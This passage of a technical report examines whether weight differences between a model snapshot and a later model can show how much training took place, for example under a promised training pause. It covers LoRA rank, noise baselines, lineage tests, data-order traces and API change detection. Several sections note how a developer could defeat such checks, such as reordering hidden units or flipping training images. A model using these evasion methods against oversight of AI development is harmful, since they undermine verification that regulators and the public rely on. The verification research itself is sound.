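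Weight decay and Adam weaken even this bound. Weight decay subtracts a fraction of the snapshot's weights, which usually have full rank. Adam rescales every entry of the matrix separately, which can raise the rank. Momentum doesn't weaken the bound, because it only combines past gradients, as *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) notes.

A small example shows how. *Initialization using Update Approximation is a Silver Bullet* (2024) points out that Adam's first step is approximately the learning rate times the sign of each gradient entry. Take a gradient whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i-j+\tfrac12$. For a 3 × 3 matrix, taking signs gives

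$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&-1.5\\1.5&0.5&-0.5\\2.5&1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left has rank two, so two tokens could produce it. The one on the right has rank three. The same pattern in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has rank 4,096, the maximum, so a single Adam update on two tokens can have full rank. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) proves that Adam can produce full-rank updates even when every gradient is a multiple of one rank-one matrix.

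The same paper notes that rank is a coarse measure, because a full-rank matrix can still have one dominant direction. The sign pattern nearly does, since its stable rank is only about 2.5 at any matrix size. Stable rank might therefore reveal something about the amount of training even where rank does not. It probably wouldn't with Muon, which evens out the singular values, so one ordinary batch could bring the stable rank close to its maximum.

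### LoRA stays at low rank however long it runs

LoRA freezes the original matrix and trains only an added product of two thin ones:

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and starts at zero, $A$ has $r$ rows and starts at random values, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r=16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank of $\Delta W$ cannot exceed $r$.

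*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) explains that developers can add the product into the weights before deployment. The later model then has the same form as any other, but a verifier with the snapshot can still subtract the snapshot's weights and find that at most $r$ singular values stand out in each matrix of differences. Rounding to bf16 adds a little noise in every direction, so the verifier should count only singular values above some threshold. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) uses such a count to work out which models descend from which.

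The limit on rank doesn't depend on the number of updates. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on up to 20 billion tokens of code with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. LoRA skips the gradients for the frozen weights, so training takes roughly $4N$ FLOP per token, or 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the longest runs. That is nearly twice the compute of OLMo's mid-training. Yet the rank-16 run changed each matrix by at most rank 16, the same limit that applies after one update. If the company with the 500-update security fix produced a rank-16 weight delta, the delta would be as consistent with a run like this one as with the company's account.

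A low-rank weight change can even take more training than a higher-rank change that gives a similar result. In these experiments, LoRA at rank 256 took 20 billion tokens to score 0.224 on HumanEval, a programming test. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, scored 0.218 after 4 billion tokens.

Repeated merging can raise the rank. Horwitz and colleagues note that the weight difference between two LoRA models with the same base has a rank of at most the sum of their ranks, and the same bound applies to successive merges. If a verifier knows that a developer always uses rank 16, a weight delta of rank 48 implies at least three merges. Without that knowledge, the delta could equally have come from a single run at rank 48. After 256 merges at rank 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 delta could have full rank.

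Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found another trace of LoRA by comparing the singular directions of each weight matrix before and after training. LoRA often adds strong directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that resemble none of the original ones. Full fine-tuning almost never put any intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions. When they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn and merged a LoRA after each, every task added its own intruder dimensions.

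The number of intruders also depends on the amount of training in some settings. With LoRA at rank 8, RoBERTa gained more intruders when it trained on more of a dataset, though the count eventually levelled off. Each run made up to five passes over its data, so a larger dataset also meant more updates. At rank 1, the count was about the same for every dataset size. A higher learning rate also produced more intruders, as did a poor choice of $\alpha$ at high ranks. A verifier who counted intruders would therefore need to know the training recipe, just as one who measured distance would.

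High rank doesn't reliably indicate the amount of training either. *HyperAdapt* (2025) produces a high-rank change to an $m\times n$ matrix by training only $m+n$ numbers, which rescale its rows and columns. In each of these methods, the rank depends on which numbers the developer chose to train. The rank can still expose a false account of the training. A developer who claims full fine-tuning would need to explain why the change to every matrix has rank 16.

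A verifier who fails to detect a merged LoRA could apply the earlier lower bound on updates and "prove" far more updates than took place. The bound relies on a limit to how far one Adam update can move a number it trains directly, but LoRA trains the entries of $A$ and $B$ instead of the weights themselves. Biderman and colleagues describe an initialization in which the entries of $A$ have a typical size of one, and they recommend $\alpha=2r$. With $r=16$, the first update could then move a single weight by about 25 times the learning rate. They also found that LoRA's best learning rates are about ten times those of full fine-tuning.

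### Full fine-tuning and the noise baseline

Full fine-tuning doesn't cap the rank of the weight change, so the rank may grow with training. Biderman and colleagues found some growth when they trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on 0.25 to 20 billion tokens of code. They counted the directions needed to hold 90 per cent of each weight delta's variance (its squared singular values). After 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with more data.

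But this measure has an upper limit too. For one 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrix, about 2,000 directions held 90 per cent of the variance of the original weights, and the weight delta had a similar spectrum. Random-matrix theory gives about 2,090 directions for noise of that shape, so the number could hardly grow any further. Biderman and colleagues saw the resemblance to noise and concluded that the spectra of fully fine-tuned weights were not extraordinary.

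Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, began with the same impression but found that whether it holds depends on the measure. He fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, and compared the weight deltas with the difference between two random initializations of the same model. The table shows the results for Qwen after SFT on 10,000 instructions, with each measure as a fraction of the largest possible rank.

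| Measure | How it counts directions | SFT | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | Directions that hold 90% of the squared singular values | 0.541 | 0.716 | 25% |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (sum of squared shares of energy) | 0.381 | 0.754 | 50% |
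| Stable rank | 1 / (strongest direction's share of energy) | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

By the threshold count, the weight change has 97 per cent of full rank and looks almost random, but noise has a stable rank 4.5 times higher. Both results are correct because the change has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Interpreting either number requires comparing it with the value for noise. Even for pure noise, the stable rank of a square matrix is only about a quarter of its width.

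The threshold count is useless for measuring the length of a run, since it had reached 97.5 per cent in a run of only 680 updates. Stable rank is more promising, and Altaf's other runs provide a test of it. He trained both models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. These runs used the same optimizer settings and about the same number of tokens. The code runs took fewer updates because the files were long, so he added longer code runs with 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens.

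| Training data | Qwen: updates | Qwen: stable rank | SmolLM2: updates | SmolLM2: stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 680 | 0.094 | 720 | 0.034 |
| Code, longer run | 1,820 | 0.114 | 1,800 | 0.042 |
| Instructions | 1,840 | 0.097 | 1,840 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 1,910 | 0.093 | 2,080 | 0.020 |
| Wikipedia, shuffled words | 1,920 | 0.042 | 2,090 | 0.009 |

With the same kind of data, more training made the weight change less concentrated (a higher stable rank). The difference is real, because repeating the shorter code runs with another seed and data sample changed the stable rank by at most 0.001. But the kind of data can matter more than the length of the run. On Qwen, 680 updates on code and 1,910 on Wikipedia gave almost the same stable rank. On SmolLM2, the shortest run had a higher stable rank than three of the four longer ones.

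A verifier who knew the data and the recipe could estimate the number of updates better from distance than from stable rank. The longer code run moved Qwen's weights 1.60 times as far as the shorter one. The square-root rule then gives about 1,750 updates for the longer run, an error of 4 per cent. The same calculation for SmolLM2 gives about 1,980, 10 per cent too many. Two runs per model are too few to calibrate stable rank in the same way, and it rose by only about a fifth while the number of updates rose by a factor of more than two and a half.

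Stable rank doesn't show whether the model learned anything useful either. Altaf trained Qwen with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model picked the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time on new pairs, and the second was at chance. Their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055.

Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released models of up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was between 91 and 99 per cent of full rank for every pair, and stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The Qwen2.5 family offers a rough test of much larger differences in training, because its coding and mathematics models received far more data than its instruction-tuned ones.

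| Later model | Relative displacement from the base model | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.89 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.92 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.56 | 0.200 |

The models with more training have a higher stable rank at 1.5 billion parameters but a lower one at 0.5 billion. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the recipes differ in many ways. A verifier who doesn't know a developer's recipe couldn't control for such differences either.

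Altaf also compared two models with no training path between them: the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B and the main release of the base model, which had seemed to be its parent. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so the models did not share an initialization. Yet the difference between them had a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.336 for noise, and looked like an ordinary fine-tuning change. The actual parent was a mid-training checkpoint published on a separate branch, and the change from that checkpoint had a stable rank of 0.080.

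The spectrum of a trained weight matrix is more concentrated than that of noise, and the difference between two unrelated trained matrices can have a concentrated spectrum too. A verifier who started from the wrong snapshot would get a believable spectrum, with nothing to indicate the mistake.

### Recovering the size of a training set

The closest precedent for estimating the amount of training from weights comes from image generation. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how many images someone had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with LoRA. They fine-tuned reference models on known numbers of images and recorded the singular values of the LoRA matrices in every layer. For each layer of a new model, they found the reference model with the most similar singular values and noted its number of images.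 They took the most common number across layers as their estimate.

In each experiment, the reference models came from 15 collections of images and the test models from 35 others.

| Possible numbers of images | Correct | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 92% | 42 images |

Guessing would be right 17 to 20 per cent of the time, so the singular values do carry information about the size of the dataset. However, the method only chooses from a short list of sizes, and accuracy is higher in the last row partly because the options there are further apart. With only one reference collection, the method was still right about 80 per cent of the time in the middle range.

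Salama and colleagues varied only the images and held the rest of the recipe fixed, including the number of training steps. Models trained on one image and on 50 therefore received the same number of updates and about the same training compute. The method estimates how varied the data were, so the result has limited relevance to the number of updates. The LoRA weights were larger for smaller datasets, which Salama and colleagues attribute to faster overfitting. A verifier who assumed that a larger change meant more data would have ranked these models in reverse order.

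The method also depends on matching training conditions. Changing the batch size lowered accuracy in the middle range from 86 to 82 per cent, and changing the random seed lowered it by about four points. Flipping training images horizontally, a routine way to add variety, reduced it to 60 per cent. A developer who wanted to hide the size of a dataset could flip the images with almost no extra work.

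Merging would also remove some of the evidence. Salama and colleagues used the singular values of $A$ and $B$ separately, but a merged model contains only their product. Even before merging, a developer can change these singular values without changing the model by multiplying $B$ by an invertible matrix and $A$ by its inverse. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) describes networks that take LoRA weights as input and give the same output after such a change.

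Later work on language models has had other goals. *W2T* (2026) uses LoRA weights for Llama-3.2-3B, another open model from Meta, to predict test accuracy and to find adapters trained for the same task. One of its collections contains 10,000 training runs with randomized settings, the kind of variation that a test of training length would need. Salama and colleagues leave pretraining to future work, noting that it would require scaling the method to much larger datasets and weight matrices.

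## Lineage tests on released models

Every estimate so far assumes that the later model descends from the snapshot. A verifier should check this first, because two models with no common origin can give a believable weight delta, as Altaf's mismatched OLMo 2 pair did. Lineage tests check for descent, and the best of them still identify a descendant after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. Because these tests are so robust to further training, they are probably poor measures of how much took place.

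### An exact test for a common origin

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models started from separate random draws of weights. They treat only the starting weights as random, so two models with different random seeds count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other's outputs.

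To reject the null hypothesis, a verifier has to know how similar two unrelated models would look by chance. Training hundreds of unrelated models to find out is impossible, but the verifier can instead shuffle the hidden units in copies of one model, which takes almost no compute. Hidden units are the several thousand intermediate values computed by the MLP block in each layer of a language model. Their order is arbitrary. Their starting weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, and SGD and Adam apply the same update rule to all of them, so training was exactly as likely to produce the same model with its units in any other order. If two models are unrelated, the first should therefore resemble the second no more than a shuffled copy of the first does.

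The simplest version of the test makes 99 shuffled copies of the first model and measures the distance from the second model to the original and to each copy. If the original is the closest of the 100, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis) is 0.01. It can't go lower without more copies, so very strong evidence would take an enormous number of them. A second version avoids the copies altogether:

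1. Take the matrix that feeds the hidden units of one layer, from both models. Each row holds the weights of one unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.
3. Compare the matching with the original order. In related models, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models the matching is a random shuffle. With $h$ units, and $\pi(i)$ the partner of unit $i$, the Spearman rank correlation is
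$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$
and its known distribution under random shuffling gives a p-value for the layer.
4. Combine the layers. Under the null hypothesis their p-values are independent, so $-2\sum_\ell\ln p_\ell$ over $L$ layers follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom (Fisher's method).

The p-value is valid however the second model was trained, so a developer can test someone else's model without trusting its maker. But anyone can hide a real relationship by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built another version of the test to handle reordered units.

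Among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form six separate families, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related. The test identified all 69. The table shows some comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Second model | Related? | p-value, distance with 99 copies | p-value, matching of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the first generation) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5, a chat model | Yes | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
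| CodeLlama | Yes | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma, a mathematics model | Yes | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

Llemma is the hardest of these cases. It had trained on 750 billion tokens since Llama 2, or 37.5 per cent of the number used to pretrain Llama 2. This additional training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the $6NT$ rule.

The test gave the same tiny p-value when comparing Llama 2 70B with Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, so the two are related. Comparing Llama 2 70B with Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture, gave 0.57. Similar training did not produce a false match either. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different seeds and compared them at four points between 100 million and 18 billion tokens. The matching test gave p-values from 0.64 to 0.82.

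### Why the p-value does not measure training

All 69 related pairs have the same reported p-value in the matching test, 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. This is the smallest positive number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, and any smaller p-value is reported as the same number. A verifier who saw only these p-values could not tell Vicuna from Llemma.

Very little similarity is enough to reach that floor. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with about 11,000 hidden units each. If only 7 per cent of the units in every layer matched their counterparts and the rest matched at random, each layer's correlation would be about 0.07, which gives a p-value near 10⁻¹³. Combining the 32 p-values would give a result below 10⁻³⁰⁸.

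Working with logarithms would remove the floor, but the test still wouldn't measure how much training took place. The correlation depends only on which units match, not on how closely. If every unit still matches its earlier version, the correlation is exactly 1, whether the weights have moved by 0.1 per cent or by 50 per cent. Units can also keep matching after large changes to their weights. Each unit in Llama 2 7B has a row of 4,096 weights, and among 11,000 random rows of that length, the best chance match has a cosine similarity of only about 0.06. A row could turn by more than 80 degrees before a random row resembled the old one more closely. Real rows are less random, so the true margin is probably smaller, but it still leaves room for a great deal of training.

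A low p-value also doesn't establish whether either model descends from the other. Zhu and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish a model and its fine-tune from two models with a common ancestor. In the case of the developer who promised on 1 March to stop training, the snapshot and the September model could both be fine-tunes of an older base model. The weight delta would then combine the training on both branches, and all of that training may have happened before March.

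### Recovering a family tree

Horwitz and colleagues reconstructed whole family trees of models, in which an edge connects each model to the one it was directly fine-tuned from. They found that the distance between two models' weights grows with the number of edges between them. In a tree of 21 models over three generations, the correlation was 0.99.

An edge in a model lineage represents one fine-tuning event of any length, so the number of edges indicates the amount of training only when those events are similar in length. In one collection of fully fine-tuned image models, each run made two to five passes over 10,000 images in batches of 64, or roughly 310 to 790 updates. Those runs are similar enough that counting edges gives a rough count of updates. The 750 billion tokens behind Llemma would make one edge if its developers had released no intermediate model, and so would a 500-update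 security fix.

Distance is the same in both directions, so the method needs something else to tell parent from child. Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie far from the average:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(w-\mu)^4]}{\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,[(w-\mu)^2]\bigr)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean weight in a layer. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and rises with the number of outliers. In their experiments it rose almost steadily during pretraining and fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. Their algorithm adds a penalty to every edge that runs against this trend, then finds the directed tree with the lowest total cost.

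The method placed 94 per cent of the edges correctly, including their direction, on 105 fully fine-tuned models from five unrelated base models, and 79 per cent on a larger tree of 121 models over five generations. It also recovered the published history of five versions of Stable Diffusion with one mistake, which was to identify version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 rather than its sibling.

The user has to specify whether each model came from pretraining or fine-tuning, because the direction of the trend depends on it. For the Stable Diffusion versions, Horwitz and colleagues chose the pretraining setting, although each version started from an already trained model. In a dispute over a pause, the two sides may disagree about which kind of training took place. A verifier who accepted a false account of the training could conclude that the later model was the ancestor of the snapshot.

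Kurtosis changes steadily during a run, so it might be usable as a measure of the run's length. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned five image models at each of nine learning rates. Kurtosis fell steadily in every run that learned the task, but it became noisy once the error on held-out images stopped improving. Training beyond that point would be hard to measure this way. A developer who did some continued pretraining and then some fine-tuning could also push the kurtosis up and back down.

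The tree approach is more useful for the common ancestor problem. When Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned one image model three times with the same recipe and different seeds, the resulting models were further from each other than from their parent. Independent training runs should give this pattern, because two models that each move a distance $d$ from their parent in unrelated directions end up about $1.4d$ apart. A verifier who can also get the older base model can therefore check whether the snapshot lies between the base and the later model or on a separate branch.

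### Do graded scores do better?

Altaf checked his pairs of models using the cosine similarity between their full sets of weights, which gives a continuous scale from identical to unrelated.

| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Seven base models and their instruct versions | 0.99 or more |
| Three base models and their code or mathematics versions | 0.20–0.60 |
| SFT version of OLMo 2 1B and its actual parent | 0.995 |
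| The same SFT version and the main release of the base model | 0.00 |

The low values for the heavily trained code and mathematics versions show that this score falls with more training, but it adds little information beyond distance. For two weight vectors of equal length, a relative displacement $r$ corresponds to a cosine of $1-r^2/2$. The score therefore depends on the learning rate and the rest of the recipe just as distance does, and because $r$ is squared, small movements barely change it. Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct, with a displacement of 0.078, would have a cosine of 0.997. For the long RL stage of Olmo 3 7B Think, the cosine would be 0.9999997.

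A high cosine doesn't identify the parent either. The Allen Institute ran the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B three times, and the SFT model continues from the third run. The SFT model's cosine with the other two runs is 0.991, so a verifier who set the threshold at 0.99 would accept all three as its parent. Comparing the candidates gives the right answer here, but the verifier must have the real parent among them.

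*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) comes closest to grading the amount of training. Its tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with those of known base models. If it finds a parent, it uses the cosine similarity and some checks on the model's structure to classify the model as a copy, a quantized copy (one stored at lower precision), a fine-tune, or a heavier continuation. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 released models whose developers had documented the parentage. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and made no false matches in 107 other pairs.

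Four classes are much coarser than a count of updates, and they can be hard to tell apart. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine of 0.998 with the original, although it had received no further training. The value for Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct, which had been post-trained, was about the same, so a verifier couldn't tell rounding from fine-tuning by cosine alone.

*Training Leaves Traces* proposes a score based on the product, in each block, of the matrices that lead into and out of the hidden units. All trained models of this type tend to develop a similar component along the diagonal of that product, so the method subtracts it and compares what is left. The score is the average cosine over the blocks, which is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. In a test on public models, it correctly separated three documented descendants of Llama 2 from seven independently trained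 models.

Because the score is graded, long further training might lower it gradually. To estimate the amount of training from the score, a verifier would need scores for many descendants with known training histories, and three are not enough. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and quantization also change the weights used in the score, without any training. The method's statistical guarantee is also much weaker than that of the permutation test. With $n$ unrelated models for comparison, the p-value can be no lower than $1/(n+1)$, or one in eight for the seven used here, and even that assumes the seven are independent.

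Research on lineage has mostly moved away from measuring change. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) sorts pairs of models into those with independent origins, those from the same series, and those with a shared base. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) treats the effect of long continued training on weight features as a weakness of existing tests. It instead compares the paths that computations take through the models, because descendants stay close to the path of their source. This is better for detecting stolen models, but weight features are more useful for estimating how much a model has trained since a checkpoint, because they change with training.

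### Traces of the order of the training data

A verifier with only query access can't match hidden units. It can compare the models' outputs, but models trained on similar data often behave alike. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier output-similarity test to two independently trained Pythia models. The pair scored 0.798, higher than the 0.771 between one of the models and its own fine-tune. The test would have classified the independent pair as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

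Their alternative relies on the order in which a model saw its training data. Language models tend to remember recent examples better than older ones. The verifier takes a sample of the original training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. It then subtracts the same measurement for an unrelated reference model, which removes much of the difference between easy and hard texts, and computes the rank correlation between the result and each example's position in the training run. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model can't show any correlation except by chance, so the p-value is exact.

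The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they are easy to detect with a large sample. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The method also showed that a released 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was mislabeled. It was supposedly trained on data without duplicates, but it matched the order of the data with duplicates.

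If later training overwrites the older traces, the strength of the correlation might indicate how much of it there was. A weaker version of the test, which uses only text that the suspect model wrote and counts the short word sequences it shares with each training batch, provides some evidence of this. Kuditipudi and colleagues used it to test later checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model for a correlation with the order of the model's first 100,000 training steps.

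| Further steps after the first 100,000 | Median p-value, 6.4 million tokens of text | Median p-value, 19.2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 0.00026 |
| 10,000 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 30,000 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 43,000 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

The trace fades, but a verifier could not use it to determine the number of training steps. With the larger sample, the median p-value is the same after 30,000 steps as after 10,000.

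The trace can be detected for much longer with access to token probabilities. In the same model, the order of the first 70,000 steps was still detectable after another 70,000 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). In a final OLMo checkpoint, the order of the first pass over the data was detectable after 544 billion more tokens (p < 10⁻¹⁰). For a later OLMo version with 2.3 trillion more tokens, the evidence was weaker (p < 10⁻⁴), even though the test used four times as many query tokens. This is consistent with the trace fading slowly, although the two models also differ in other ways.

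These p-values can't be used directly to estimate the amount of training, because they depend on how many sequences the verifier tests. The Pythia result used 40,000 sequences and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.086. The same correlation would give a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ with 10,000 sequences and about 10⁻²⁵⁸ with 160,000. The p-values also depend on the model's size, since larger models memorize more.

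Several results suggest that the correlation itself, though free of those flaws, would also be a poor measure of how much training followed. The Pythia models trained on deduplicated data made one full pass over it and part of a second, in a new order. In six of the seven correctly labelled base models, the order of the first pass gave the smaller p-value, even though the first pass should have left the fainter trace. Post-training can leave the trace almost unchanged. For OLMo 2 7B, the p-value was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the base model, 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ after SFT, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ after DPO and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the final instruct model.

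Some fine-tunes erase the correlation. Three derivatives of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models had p-values above 10⁻⁵, and all three had become much worse at predicting their original training data, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models. The correlation seems to disappear when the model forgets its original data, and forgetting depends on the learning rate and the new data as well as the number of updates. A verifier could resume training from the snapshot and record how quickly the correlation falls, but would need the developer's true recipe, as with distance.

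The test also requires the order of the training data, which usually only the developer has. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. This is less than a full training transcript but more than most developers publish.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) recovers directed family trees without the weights, but requires more than ordinary query access. As in the trees of Horwitz and colleagues, an edge shows that one model descends from another, not how much training separates them.

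### Noticing a change through an API

An outside researcher could discover in September that the developer's service runs different weights by tracking the log-probabilities it returns. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x" and records the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its answer. These vary slightly between identical requests, so a permutation test compares the averages from two periods. On five open models, the method detected one step of fine-tuning on one example. Hourly monitoring of a model at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year.

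Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but they couldn't confirm what had happened in any of them. Two providers declined to share details and two others didn't reply. The method also responds to new chips or new serving software, so an alarm doesn't prove that the weights changed. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't need them and works from the first token of each answer.

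Chauvin and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to measuring the size of a change. To help interpret such a measurement, we can look at their record of how far the weights moved when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct in two ways, at the same learning rate and with one example per step.

| Steps | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
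| 256 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

LoRA was much harder to detect than full fine-tuning at the same number of steps, which they attribute to the model moving a smaller distance. After 256 steps of LoRA, the model had moved about as far as after one step of full fine-tuning. If the API's response tracks that distance, as they propose, a verifier who assumed full fine-tuning would mistake the 256 LoRA steps for a single step of full fine-tuning.

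## Re-parameterization: changed weights, unchanged behaviour

Reordering a model's hidden units prevents the exact test for a common origin from detecting its ancestry. It also makes distance from the snapshot meaningless as a measure of training, because it changes nearly every weight without any training and leaves the outputs the same. Transformers, the networks behind almost all language models, allow several such changes.

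### Ways to change the weights and keep the outputs

A transformer represents each token by an internal vector of several thousand numbers. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own results to it. Within a layer, several attention heads work side by side to gather information from other tokens, and an MLP block then processes each token through its hidden units. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list the main changes that leave such a network's outputs alone:

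- A developer can reorder the hidden units of a block if each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move together. The block adds up the units' contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on order. The same holds for attention heads.
- In most current models, a hidden unit multiplies two numbers, which come from two separate rows of weights (the gate row and the up row). Doubling the up row and halving the unit's outgoing weights cancels out.
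- Layers read the internal vector through a normalization step, which divides out its length. A rotation doesn't change the length, so the developer can rotate everything that layers write and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads.
- An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying a query from one by a key from the other. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) points out that the query and key matrices matter only through their product, so an invertible change to one can cancel a matching change to the other. The matrices for values and outputs form a similar pair.

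Zhang and Goldstein (2025) find in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that sign changes are nearly the only re-parameterization possible inside a query–key pair when a model normalizes its queries and keys and also rotates them to encode token positions.

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the effect on distance:

$$f(x)=1\cdot\phi(2x)+3\cdot\phi(-x).$$

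Here $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The two incoming weights and two outgoing weights are $(2,-1,1,3)$. Swapping the units gives $(-1,2,3,1)$. Both versions return the same output for every input, such as 2 for $x=1$ and 3 for $x=-1$. But the difference between their weights is $(-3,3,2,-2)$, which has length $\sqrt{26}$, while the original weights have length $\sqrt{15}$. The relative displacement is therefore 1.32, more than Olmo 3 7B moved over a million steps of pretraining.

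The same happens in the earlier 7-billion-parameter example, where a typical weight is 0.02 and the learning rate is 10⁻⁵. Shuffling the hidden units changes a typical MLP weight by about 0.028. If each update moves a weight by at most the learning rate, that change implies at least 2,800 updates. A random walk with steps of one learning rate would need 8 million. Even the lower bound, normally the more reliable result, is wrong here because the true number of updates is zero. A developer who did train the model could also attribute the whole distance to reordering, and no one could refute that from the raw distance alone.

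### The smallest distance over all equivalent versions

The remedy is to compare the snapshot with whichever equivalent version of the later model lies closest to it:

$$D_{\min}=\min_{g\in G}\,\bigl\|\,g(\theta_{\text{later}})-\theta_{\text{snapshot}}\bigr\|.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights and $G$ for the set of changes that preserve outputs. In the two-unit example, $G$ includes the swap, and $D_{\min}$ is zero.

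If a developer trains a model and then scrambles it, undoing the scrambling is one of the options in $G$. $D_{\min}$ therefore can't exceed the distance that training covered, so it is safe to use in a lower bound on updates. But a verifier whose search misses the closest version will overestimate $D_{\min}$ and may accuse the developer of training that never happened. Evidence of closeness is more reliable, because any equivalent version near the snapshot proves that $D_{\min}$ is small, however the verifier found it.

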